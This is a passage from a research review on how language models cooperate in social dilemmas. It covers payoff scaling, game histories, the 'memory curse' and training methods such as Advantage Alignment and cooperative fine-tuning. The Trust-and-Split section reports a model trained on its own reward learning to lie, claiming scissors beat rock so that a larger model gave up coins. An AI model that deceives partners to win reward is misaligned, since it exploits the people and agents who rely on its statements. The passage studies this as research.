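Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also wrote 48 games with random payoffs and the names Circle and Square. Six of these were social dilemmas, in which the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one and at most 2% in four others. A model's cooperation in the standard dilemma is therefore weak evidence of how it will act in another game with the same kind of conflict.

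### The size of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number shouldn't affect a player who cares only about the payoffs, because the multiplier cancels out of (T − R)/(T − P) and the order of the outcomes stays the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this on five commercial models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Copies of the same model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas presented as a criminal interrogation, with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 multiplied by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. Across 10,000 games in five languages, every model's cooperation changed with the multiplier.

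| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The models responded differently to the size of the penalties. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary values, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Averaged over all five models, cooperation varied by only 15 percentage points, because some of these changes cancelled out. The largest changes came at small scales, where penalties become decimals such as 0.02, so the models may have been responding to how the numbers were written as much as to their size.

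Scale also changed the effect of instructions. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini instead cooperated about 21 and 22 points more under the cooperative instruction. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale. Han and colleagues don't know why. The Arabic and Chinese prompts mistakenly asked the model to maximise a reward while listing penalties, but this can't account for the scale effect, because English was the most sensitive language for four of the five models.

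In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, doubling each payoff and adding one hardly affected the larger models. But they changed the payoffs much less than Han and colleagues did, and they kept the action names Cooperate and Defect, whereas Han and colleagues used Option A and Option B. The size of the payoffs may matter more when the action names don't already push a model towards one answer.

### Comparing people with language models

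A game's mathematical form alone doesn't predict what will carry over, because both people and language models also respond to how the game looks. An agent may act differently in two dilemmas with the same incentives because the actions have different names, or similarly in two games with different incentives because it treats them as the same kind of game. But appearance doesn't always determine what people do. The students in Duffy and Fehr's study changed their behaviour almost completely when the payoffs changed, even though the actions kept the same names.

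The comparison is weak, partly because people in the spillover experiments had just played another game, while the language models in these two studies had not. Changing a label or a multiplier shows what a model responds to in the current game, but only suggests what might trigger something it learned earlier. The models' earlier environment was their training text, which the researchers didn't control. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found signs of the late rise towards cooperation in a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the rise comes from the original text, but doesn't show which parts of the text mattered.

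The evidence about descriptions is also less certain for people. Knez and Camerer's relabelling experiment had too few students to settle the question, and Bednar and colleagues never varied the buttons. Multiplying the payoffs by ten in a paid experiment also means that people play for ten times as much money, which gives them a reason to act differently if they care about anything besides the payoffs. For a model, it changes only the numbers in the prompt.

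Finally, each model played against a copy of itself. If a new label makes both copies slightly more likely to defect in the first round, each may then respond to the other's defection, and the difference can grow over the rest of the game. The cooperation rates therefore combine the effects of the label and the partner's response. Cooperation in the first round alone, or against a scripted partner, would measure the label's effect more directly.

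## Does a history of earlier games change how a language model plays the next?

A language model can carry experience from one game to the next through its prompt alone, as a record or summary of earlier play.

### Lessons from earlier games

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Hachem Madmoun and Salem Lahlou had four models play together: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. They compared groups by their payoffs in a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Each player gets 20 tokens a round, and the pot grows by a factor of 1.6, as in Peysakhovich and Rand's version. After contributing, players can punish each other, paying one token for every three the target loses.

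Some groups played only this game. Others first played a short public goods game without punishment. A third set played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version of it and the short public goods game, always in that order, before the final game. The last set played the same games in random order. The fixed-order condition had 29 runs, and the others had 30 each.

| Earlier games | Average payoff (tokens) | Standard deviation |
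| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 211.7 | 22.7 |
| Short public goods game | 199.0 | 52.8 |
| Same games in random order | 182.0 | 39.8 |
| Two dilemmas, then short public goods game | 153.6 | 40.1 |

After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, read the logs and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which the researchers added to the prompts for later games. The models playing the games saw these lessons but not the record of their earlier games. In one run, the lesson from the two-player dilemma suggested either cooperating unconditionally or defecting from the first round to avoid being the only cooperator. The lesson from the four-player dilemma recommended defecting from the start. The third, from the public goods game, was that immediate defection is best when there is no punishment or communication.

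Madmoun and Lahlou call the effect of these lessons "learned pessimism". Agents that have seen cooperation fail in short games expect it to fail in a longer one, so they defect before seeing whether the others will cooperate. One DeepSeek agent cited the lesson from the four-player dilemma when it decided to defect in the first round of the final game.

The lessons did not fit the final game well, because the first two were about games of three rounds and the third was about games without punishment. But the pessimistic conclusion isn't clearly a mistake. The final game had a known length of exactly ten rounds, and punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so a purely selfish player who expects the others to be equally selfish should never contribute or punish.

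### Did the order of the games matter?

The only comparison of order is between the random and fixed sequences. Payoffs were 28.4 tokens lower in the fixed order. The standard deviations give this difference a standard error of

√(39.8²/30 + 40.1²/29) ≈ 10.4,

and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 49 tokens. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the size of the difference is very uncertain. At face value, order accounts for about half of the 58 tokens that groups lost by playing the earlier games in the fixed order.

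However, the random sequences may also have given the models fewer earlier games to learn from. The paper quotes a model in one of these runs that was playing the game with punishment third, so the researchers seem to have shuffled all four games, including the one used for the comparison. If that game was equally likely to come in any of the four positions, it followed 1.5 other games on average, compared with three in the fixed order.

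This difference in exposure could explain the whole result. The midpoint between the payoff after no earlier games and the payoff after three is 182.7, almost exactly what groups with random sequences earned. If each earlier game lowered a group's payoff by about 19 tokens, the payoffs would look much the same even if order had no effect. A cleaner test would shuffle only the first three games and always put the game with punishment last.

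In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models the same environments in different orders. Fifty agents based on GPT-5 repeatedly decided whether to join an activity, such as a conference, that becomes more valuable as more agents join. They faced the same six prices in one of four orders: rising steadily, falling steadily, moving from the extremes towards the middle, or moving from the middle towards the extremes. Before choosing, each agent predicted how many would join.

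When prices had moved steadily in one direction, a longer history made the predictions less scattered and brought them somewhat closer to the equilibrium. With the other two orders, history did little to help agents coordinate, and their predictions diverged more. Liu and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary. The four sequences also ended at different prices, and the agents weren't then tested on a common game. So the experiment suggests that order affects how models use a history to make predictions, but doesn't show that it leaves them with different dispositions.

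### Pessimism or punishment?

To test whether the lessons caused the low payoffs, Madmoun and Lahlou repeated the fixed sequence but replaced the strategic lessons with generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully. The average payoff rose from 153.6 to 251.1 tokens. They also classified the reasoning agents wrote before acting, and found learned pessimism in 62% of cases with the strategic lessons and in fewer than 5% with the generic advice.

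They conclude that the lessons caused the harm, rather than the sequence of games. This is plausible, but the lessons seem to have been all that the models carried from one game to the next. Models given neutral lessons therefore had nothing to learn from and should have played like the groups with no earlier games, but they earned 39 tokens more. Perhaps the generic advice helped, or perhaps payoffs vary between batches of runs for other reasons.

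Another result points to the second explanation. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same game, again without earlier games or communication, yielded an average of 184.4 tokens. That is about 27 fewer than the 211.7 in the main experiment, a difference about as large as the one between the two orders.

The classification of the agents' reasoning is weaker evidence than the percentages make it seem. Models that had read only generic advice had no lessons about defection to cite, and models that had read such lessons may have mentioned them without being influenced by them.

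It is also unclear whether the strategic lessons reduced cooperation. The paper gives a cooperation rate of 0.0% with both kinds of lesson, which can't mean that nobody contributed. If nobody contributes or punishes, each player finishes with 200 tokens. Each token a player contributes adds 0.6 to the group's total, and each token spent on punishment removes four, one from the punisher and three from the target. To average 251.1, players must have contributed at least 85 tokens each over the ten rounds. To average 153.6, they must have spent at least 11.6 tokens each on punishment.

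The models that read the strategic lessons would have earned more if they had all given up on cooperation and not punished each other. Expecting others to defect can't by itself push the average payoff below 200, so punishment must have done so. Learned pessimism doesn't explain why models that expected defection would give up some of their own payoff to punish it.

Payoffs can fall even when cooperation rises. In a separate experiment with the same kind of game, letting each agent send one word raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the lower payoffs to exploitation and punishment of the agents that had signalled cooperation. They do report that contributions fell fastest after the fixed sequence, so the strategic lessons may also have reduced cooperation, but the difference in payoffs doesn't measure by how much.

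Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that none of the planned sequences began with a game in which cooperation is easy. A four-player stag hunt from another of their experiments was a good candidate. Groups of four different models never cooperated in it without communication, but did so 96.7% of the time when each could first broadcast a single word. Starting a sequence with the version with communication would have shown whether models can also learn optimism, or whether strategic advice from any earlier game makes them play worse.

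### When a model sees more of its own past

What a lesson says depends on who writes it. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead gave models the record of play and varied how much of it they could see. The record always came from the same game with the same partners, so the experiment measures how earlier rounds affect a model's later play within one game, not spillover between games.

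The study tested seven open models in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game in which both players move at once, and a traveler's dilemma. In a traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a sum of money. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever made it also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty, so each wants to claim slightly less than the other. Copies of one model played together for up to 500 rounds and were told that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. They could see a fixed number of recent rounds, from none to 80.

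Models usually defected most when they saw no history and cooperated most when they saw just a few rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation was lower with 80 visible rounds than with two. In the other ten, it stayed at about 95% or higher however long the history was. Liu and colleagues call the decline the memory curse, and its size depended on both the model and the game. In the trust game, Mistral-7B's cooperation fell by only 3 percentage points, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 93% to 7%. But in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round whenever it could see any history.

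They suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that a long record keeps both visible for many rounds. This gives the two players more reason to distrust each other, and their new defections enter the record too. To check whether a long memory itself makes a player less cooperative, they paired a model that saw two rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the copy with the longer memory cooperated 10 to 28 points less than its partner for all five models tested, even though both had played the same rounds.

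Results were less consistent in groups of three. Llama-4-Scout cooperated in about 90% of its choices in public goods groups that mixed short and long memories, compared with 83% when everyone had a short memory and 46% when everyone had a long one. So a player with a long memory doesn't always reduce its group's cooperation.

A long prompt might also confuse a model regardless of what the record contains. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust game prompt but replaced most of them with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table shows how often each model then cooperated.

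| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

Every model cooperated more when given a long, mostly cooperative record than when given a short, real one. The record's length alone therefore can't explain the decline in this game.

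The effect of the invented rounds faded as more real ones followed them. With 40 invented rounds and then 40 real ones, Llama-4-Scout cooperated only 12% of the time. It may have given more weight to recent rounds, or the record may have contained too many defections. The invented rounds always came first, so the results fit either explanation. Moving the same 40 cooperative rounds from the beginning of the record to the end would test whether order matters.

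*CoopEval* (2026) reports that models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. The models might start by cooperating with an unknown partner and later search its record for reasons to defect, but this is speculation.

### Does reasoning make the decline worse?

Models in the main experiment wrote out their reasoning before each move. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of its trust game choices when Liu and colleagues asked only for the move, but in 7% when it reasoned first. This fits Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's finding that reasoning made larger models defect more in the prisoner's dilemma.

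But the largest drops overstate the general effect, because the paper highlights the game in which reasoning hurt each model most. Even in its highlighted game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated only 9% of the time without reasoning and 4% with it. Reasoning helped in some games. With 80 visible rounds of the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B earned an average of 1.26 points per round when it reasoned and 1.00 when it didn't, which is what each player earns if nobody contributes.

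The kind of reasoning may matter more than whether a model reasons at all. Liu and colleagues counted words about the future, such as "long-term" and "reputation", and words about risk and past behavior, such as "betray" and "pattern". With 80 visible rounds, words about the future made up 50% of the words counted in the combinations of model and game that stayed cooperative, and 34% in the others. Cooperation itself could cause this difference, since models have little betrayal to write about when players never defect.

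To test whether thinking about the future causes cooperation, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights alone. The fine-tuned model then played all four games with 80 visible rounds:

| Game | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods game (used for training) | 50% | 100% |
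| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |

The adapter clearly changed the model's behavior in games it wasn't trained on, but it is less clear that it did so by making the model think ahead. Although the researchers chose the training examples for their reasoning rather than their actions, about 98% of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation. The model could have learned to cooperate without learning to think ahead. Training another copy on equally cooperative examples without forward-looking reasoning would help test this.

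In the trust game, the cooperative action had the same label as in the training examples, A0, so the model could have succeeded by repeating the label. That wouldn't have worked in the traveler's dilemma, where the cooperative action was labeled A3. The traveler's dilemma is therefore the best evidence of general transfer, although 12% to 25% of its runs still collapsed into defection at some history lengths.

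### Why the effect differs between training stages

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examined when this response to history appears in training. It compared 21 checkpoints from seven model families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each family had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers), and a version after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played seven games for 200 rounds, seeing at most the last two or the last 40 rounds.

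The table averages the six games in which players chose between two actions.

| Training stage | Change in cooperation with 40 visible rounds instead of 2 | Families that cooperated less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preference or reward training | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

Most of the difference had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The decline was 6.9 points larger at that stage than in the base models, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 13.7 points across the seven families. The further increase of 2.8 points after preference or reward training could be due to chance. In one family, InternLM2, the decline shrank instead, from 7.6 points in the base model to less than 3 points at both later stages.

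With 40 visible rounds, three of the seven base models contributed in at least 98% of their choices in the public goods game at every payoff level, and a fourth contributed about 48% of the time at every level. Models that hardly respond to payoffs may not respond to history either, so it would be a mistake to conclude that base models are more forgiving. Fine-tuning could strengthen the memory curse partly by teaching models to respond to what is in the prompt.

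Because copies of a model play each other, small differences between checkpoints can grow during a game and give each checkpoint a different history. Liu and colleagues therefore showed checkpoints from the later two training stages the same saved records of public goods games and asked for a single decision. When the prompt included a 99% chance of another round, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 22 after preference or reward training.

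Showing the record also lowered average contributions by 16 and 12 points in rounds that the prompt labeled as final. A player who cared only about its own payoff would keep the money in a final round, whatever the record showed. Perhaps the models were withholding help from players who had contributed little earlier, or were continuing a pattern in the text. The families varied so much that the final-round averages are very uncertain, particularly after preference or reward training.

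Tests of single decisions can miss effects that appear in repeated play. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player makes a sacrifice. Models with preference or reward training cooperated about 3 points more than models with supervised fine-tuning alone in a one-shot version, but 7 points less in repeated play. In all seven model families, their relative cooperation was lower in repeated play than in the one-shot version. A developer who tested only one-shot games might think the extra training had made the models more cooperative.

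### How fast do models adapt to a partner who changes?

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) found that models adjust quickly when a partner changes, which might not be expected if they held on to a bad history. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an opponent switched from one fixed strategy to another partway through. The best-performing model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover, compared with 5.4 for people.

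This evidence is weak because only ten people took part and the paper's accounts of its results conflict. The abstract says the models rival or surpass humans, but the introduction says the models adapted more slowly. The conclusion says people cooperated more than the model after the switch, but the reported rates are 62% for people and 67% for the model.

Even if models adapt within a few rounds, they could still suffer from the memory curse. The opponent in Singh and colleagues' study changed its strategy regardless of what the model did, so the model only had to detect the change. Two copies of a model that have been defecting against each other can keep doing so, because neither has a change in the other's play to respond to.

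The two findings would conflict more directly if a model kept defecting against a new partner who clearly cooperated. The test with mixed memories comes closest to this, because the partner with the shorter memory cooperated more often. But in the trust game that partner still defected in most rounds, so the model with the longer memory had some reason for caution. Testing a model against a scripted partner that defected for 40 rounds and then always cooperated would give a clearer answer.

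### A series of tests can be a curriculum too

Researchers often give models many tests in a row. If the model starts each test with an empty prompt and no saved notes, earlier tests can't affect later ones. If it keeps its memory of earlier tests, the series is a curriculum, and each score depends partly on what came before. For example, a model might look less trusting if it takes a trust test after a series of prisoner's dilemmas than if it takes the trust test first.

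*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' performance on ordinary tasks when they kept their memory of earlier tasks with their performance on the same tasks in fresh sessions. The models worked either as personal assistants in a simulated phone, with up to 20 tasks in a session, or as programmers, with up to 40.

After earlier work, average scores hardly changed for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek v4 Pro's fell by 5.9 percentage points. All three models wrote 20% to 60% less output and explored less, and on the assistant tasks this change began with the second task. Earlier work also made results less consistent. In eight of nine combinations of model and task set, there were fewer tasks that the model solved on every attempt.

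The models sometimes carried over assumptions without checking them. In one session, a model wrote a short program that fetched contacts but stopped after 130, then reused it in later tasks with the same limit. Across the assistant tasks, runs succeeded 77% of the time when their programs had a fixed limit like this, and 87% when their programs checked that they had found everything. Models may have written the fixed-limit programs on harder tasks, so this gap doesn't show how much harm the limits caused.

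An agent could carry over an assumption about people in the same way. If it wrote in its notes that partners in short games usually defect, it might apply that rule to a longer game without checking whether it still holds, as Madmoun and Lahlou's models may have done. This is only an analogy, because Froger and colleagues tested office and programming tasks rather than social dilemmas. They also compared remembering with forgetting and did not compare different task orders.

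Many evaluations with memory present tasks in only one order. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) describes four runs of each configuration on the same sequence of 500 programming tasks, with memory retained throughout. Repeating the sequence shows how much scores vary by chance, but comparing the runs can't reveal any effect of the order, because all four share it and their average includes it.

The order of games can also affect what an agent stores in memory. *RoutePrism* (2026) examines memory systems that group similar entries and keep one to represent each group. Which entry is kept can depend on which arrived first, so two agents that had played the same games in different orders might keep different examples of how partners behave, even if neither had forgotten anything before saving them.

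*Is One Score Enough?* (2026) acknowledges that most of its main experiments on memory use a single task order, and so don't capture the uncertainty that comes from order. Testing more orders takes a lot of compute because each one requires rerunning the whole sequence, including every update to the agent's memory.

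## Does training on one game change how a model behaves elsewhere?

Unlike a record in the prompt, training has effects that stay with a model in every later task, including tasks unrelated to games. But a model that defects more after training on a game may only have learned to play that game. Researchers have to test the model on other tasks to find out whether its disposition has changed.

### Why a model's own reward can teach it to defect

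In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on social dilemmas. Copies of a model played ten rounds together, and training made each copy's choices more likely if they had earned that copy more than average. This is ordinary reinforcement learning applied to several agents at once.

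One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which players earned 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing. The prompt left out the game's name and called the actions A and B. All the models earned more than 1 per round at first, but their earnings fell towards 1 as they learned to defect.

Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the partner does, so training each copy on its own reward makes defection more likely. The partner is learning in the same way, so both end up defecting and earning 1 per round.

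Retaliation can prevent this if it is reliable enough. Suppose the partner cooperates until the model defects, then defects in the next round with probability r. A single defection gains the model 2 immediately and loses it 3 in the next round with probability r. Piche and colleagues valued each round at 0.9 times the one before, so cooperating is better only if 2.7r is greater than 2, or r is above about 0.74. If the partner retaliates less often than that, the model does better by defecting.

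The conflict is sharper in Trust-and-Split, a game that Piche and colleagues designed. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they split the ten in proportion to what they asked for.

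Two players do best over many rounds if whoever values the coins more gets all ten, which averages 50 points each. If the player with the losing hand, who values the coins less, also claims all ten, each player gets five. That player gains 5 points and the partner loses 50. Ordinary training rewards the player for the 5 points gained but doesn't count the partner's loss. The trained models learned to reveal their hands honestly and then claim all the coins, which averaged 27.5 points each.

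Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose weights they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to take advantage of the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. The researchers had rewarded the smaller model only for the coins it got, not for lying itself.

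### Making each agent respond to how its partner treats it

One remedy is to reward each agent for the total that both players earn. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating always raises the total, so agents trained this way cooperate. But they keep cooperating with partners who exploit them. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted an earlier algorithm, Advantage Alignment, which is meant to produce agents that cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors.

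An agent's advantage in a round, A, is how much more it earned from that round onwards than it did on average in comparable games. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage, A₁(t), is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k),

where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, the sum runs over all earlier rounds k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well the agent has been doing, with more weight on recent rounds. If it has been doing well, the extra term reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, the extra term reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

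If cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, ordinary training would discourage cooperation. Suppose there was one earlier round, in which the agent's advantage was +2. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 2.43. The total is then +1.43, so training encourages cooperation. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −3.43, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than ordinary training would.

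In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way earned an average of 2.96 per round when playing copies of themselves, close to the 3 they would have earned by always cooperating. When the researchers set β to zero and changed nothing else, every run ended in defection. Against a partner that always defected, the trained agents lost the first round and then defected too.

The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split, where the greedy partners came from ordinary training.

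| How the agent was trained | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy partner | What the greedy partner earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| On the sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| With Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners, but they weren't entirely fair to generous ones. When paired with agents trained on the sum of rewards, they earned 44.9 points and their partners earned 37.1. The method was also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs for this game ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, ended in malformed output.

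Piche and colleagues then trained a new agent only on its own reward, against a fixed partner that had already learned through Advantage Alignment. The new agent learned to cooperate because its partner punished greed. Training an agent on its own reward therefore doesn't always lead to defection. The outcome also depends on the partners it meets during training, which are in practice part of its environment.

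The experiments show that training can make a model greedy or cooperative within a game, and that a model that starts out cooperative can still become greedy. But these agents played only the game they had trained on, so the experiments didn't test whether an agent that learned to take every coin would also become less trustworthy in a different game.

### From one matrix game to others

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma2-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then tested it on new games. Some copies got their own payoffs in the game as their reward, which makes them selfish. Others got a moral reward, either utilitarian (the sum of both players' payoffs) or deontological (a penalty for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated).

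The utilitarian reward gives a model a reason to cooperate even with a defector, if doing so raises the total payoff. The deontological penalty doesn't apply after the partner has defected, so it leaves the model free to cooperate or defect.

The models then played four other matrix games (games defined by a table of payoffs), including a stag hunt and a game of chicken. Tennant and colleagues report that some of the moral strategies carried over to several of these games. The result depended on the moral reward used in training and on the new game, so it wasn't a general improvement in cooperation.

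*MoralReason* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, objects that the training and test games are so similar, and the training so long, that it is hard to show that the model has generalised. A model could succeed in a similar game by repeating an action, without learning anything about its partner's welfare. This could matter a lot, since large models no longer cooperated reliably when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the actions.

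A harder test would use a game in which the best joint outcome requires the action that counts as defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The Self Interest game that Bednar and colleagues gave their students is one example. A model that had learned to maximise the total payoff would switch to that action, while one that had learned to cooperate by habit would not.

Tennant and colleagues also trained some models on two rewards in sequence, the selfish reward for the first 500 episodes and a moral one for the next 500. These models unlearned the selfish strategy they had developed.

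This is encouraging for developers who want to correct a model that has already learned to defect. But the moral reward always came last, and the model may have ended up moral for that reason. If so, selfish training after moral training would reverse the effect just as easily. Comparing these sequences with their reverse would help test this, but the comparison needs to match exposure, as the next section discusses. Good behaviour in the final stage also doesn't show that the selfish strategy is gone, because the model might return to it under a different prompt or after a little more selfish training.

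Developers can train a model to imitate an ideal player's choices instead of rewarding it for its results. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes a proof of concept by Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen in which GPT-4o played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. The researchers used mathematical descriptions of a selfish player and a moral player to work out what each would do at different payoffs, then turned those choices into training examples. Because the payoffs vary, the examples could teach a model how its choice should depend on them. However, *MoralReason* criticizes both this approach and Tennant and colleagues' for staying within game-theoretic scenarios.

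### From games to other tasks

A 2026 paper, *Pedagogical Games*, reports that training on games changed how models behaved in tasks that look nothing like those games. The researchers fine-tuned models with explicit moral rewards on games that contained only numbers and no moral language. Afterwards, the models took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The 35% figure is the largest reduction, so the typical one may be much smaller.

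The transfer occurred only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games. The environment's complexity also had to suit the model's abilities. This doesn't contradict what Tennant and colleagues found after training on a two-player game, because their test games were also matrix games. Training on two-player games may be enough for a model to do well with another partner in a similar game, but not enough to reduce harm in general.

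The paper does not establish why the public goods games worked better. One possible explanation is that a model can do well in a two-player game by copying its partner's last move, which is of little use in an ordinary task where there is no comparable move to copy. In a public goods game, the model's choice affects several players who may all behave differently, so it would have to learn a strategy that depends less on any one player. To test this, a researcher could train one model on a two-player public goods game and another on a five-player version with the same rewards and number of rounds.

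In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a voting game and then moved it to a simulated economy. In the voting game, the Red-Black Game, two teams of five play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and team members discuss each move before voting on it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to imitate cooperative arguments that Kimi-K2, a larger model, wrote for this game. Qwen3-14B therefore learned from examples of reasoning and persuasion, not from the payoffs of its own play.

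One trained model among four untrained teammates raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2% in versions of the game with stories that weren't in the training data. Teams of five trained models cooperated 95.6% of the time. To check whether any fine-tuning would have this effect, the researchers trained another copy on 10,607 examples of general reasoning. Teams of five such copies cooperated only 31% of the time, so the content of the cooperative examples seems to have mattered.

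The simulated economy was Sugarscape, in which agents move around a grid, gather sugar and spice, and die if they run out of either. Most need to trade, and agents can break their deals. Hsing and colleagues compared a population of 100 trained agents with one of 100 untrained agents. All the agents in both populations were prompted to exploit others.

| Result in Sugarscape | Untrained agents | Trained agents |
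| --- | --- | --- |
| Encounters that ended in a successful trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Deaths from old age instead of starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan | 44.3 steps | 72.4 steps |

This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning changed behaviour in a very different setting and could override an instruction to exploit others. It is weaker evidence about how one trained agent would behave among untrained exploiters, because each trained agent met only other trained agents. A small increase in willingness to trade could grow when every partner shares it. The control model with general reasoning training played only the voting game, so the Sugarscape comparison doesn't rule out a broader effect of fine-tuning.

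Hsing and colleagues suggest that the trained agents' beliefs also became more cooperative. Agents kept a score of their own character, from −1 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. The trained agents started at −0.8 and rose by an average of 0.046, while the untrained agents hardly changed. But successful trades raise this score, and the trained agents had many more of them. The small rise could therefore come from those trades rather than from a separate change in disposition.

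In populations that mixed trained and untrained agents, trades between a trained and an untrained agent succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 35% between two untrained agents. However, the trained agents in these populations also had altruistic prompts, while the untrained ones had neutral prompts, so the difference can't be attributed to training alone.

Further tests in the voting game show that a trained model can change how its partners behave without changing their weights. In teams with one trained member, cooperation fell from 62% to 38% when that member could announce its vote but not argue for it. In another test, the researchers replaced the trained members with untrained ones once teams were cooperating reliably. Cooperation in teams that had contained three trained members fell from 100% to 82.5%, still well above the 24.8% rate in teams that had never had a trained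 member.

The replacements saw the previous round's result in their prompts, so the effect could reflect precedent rather than a lasting change in any agent's disposition. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it by starting a new game with agents that had earlier met a trained one. A model trained to argue for defection had the opposite effect, lowering cooperation among untrained Llama models from 62% to 13%.

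The researchers kept training examples in which the model cooperated regardless of what its opponents did, and removed those that argued for retaliation. This choice may be risky outside the experiment. Advantage Alignment instead trains agents to punish defectors. Both methods produce cooperation among copies of the trained model, so testing an agent only against its copies wouldn't show whether a defector could exploit it.

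It isn't clear how much of the transfer to Sugarscape depended on the reasoning in the training examples and how much on the cooperative choices at the end of them. The same is true of the forward-looking adapter in the previous section.

### Training on games with a winner and a loser

Developers may train models on games to improve reasoning without intending to change social behaviour. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models against copies of themselves on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game.

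Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on average across eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning. Training it to imitate 25,000 expert games raised the average only to 39.7%. Some habits carried over to mathematics better than others. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions.

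This shows that training on games can change how a model thinks about other tasks, but it leaves open whether the model also comes to treat other people as opponents. Liu and colleagues scored their models on new games by how often they won. A higher win rate could come from better reasoning or from greater ruthlessness, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. They left cooperative games for future work.

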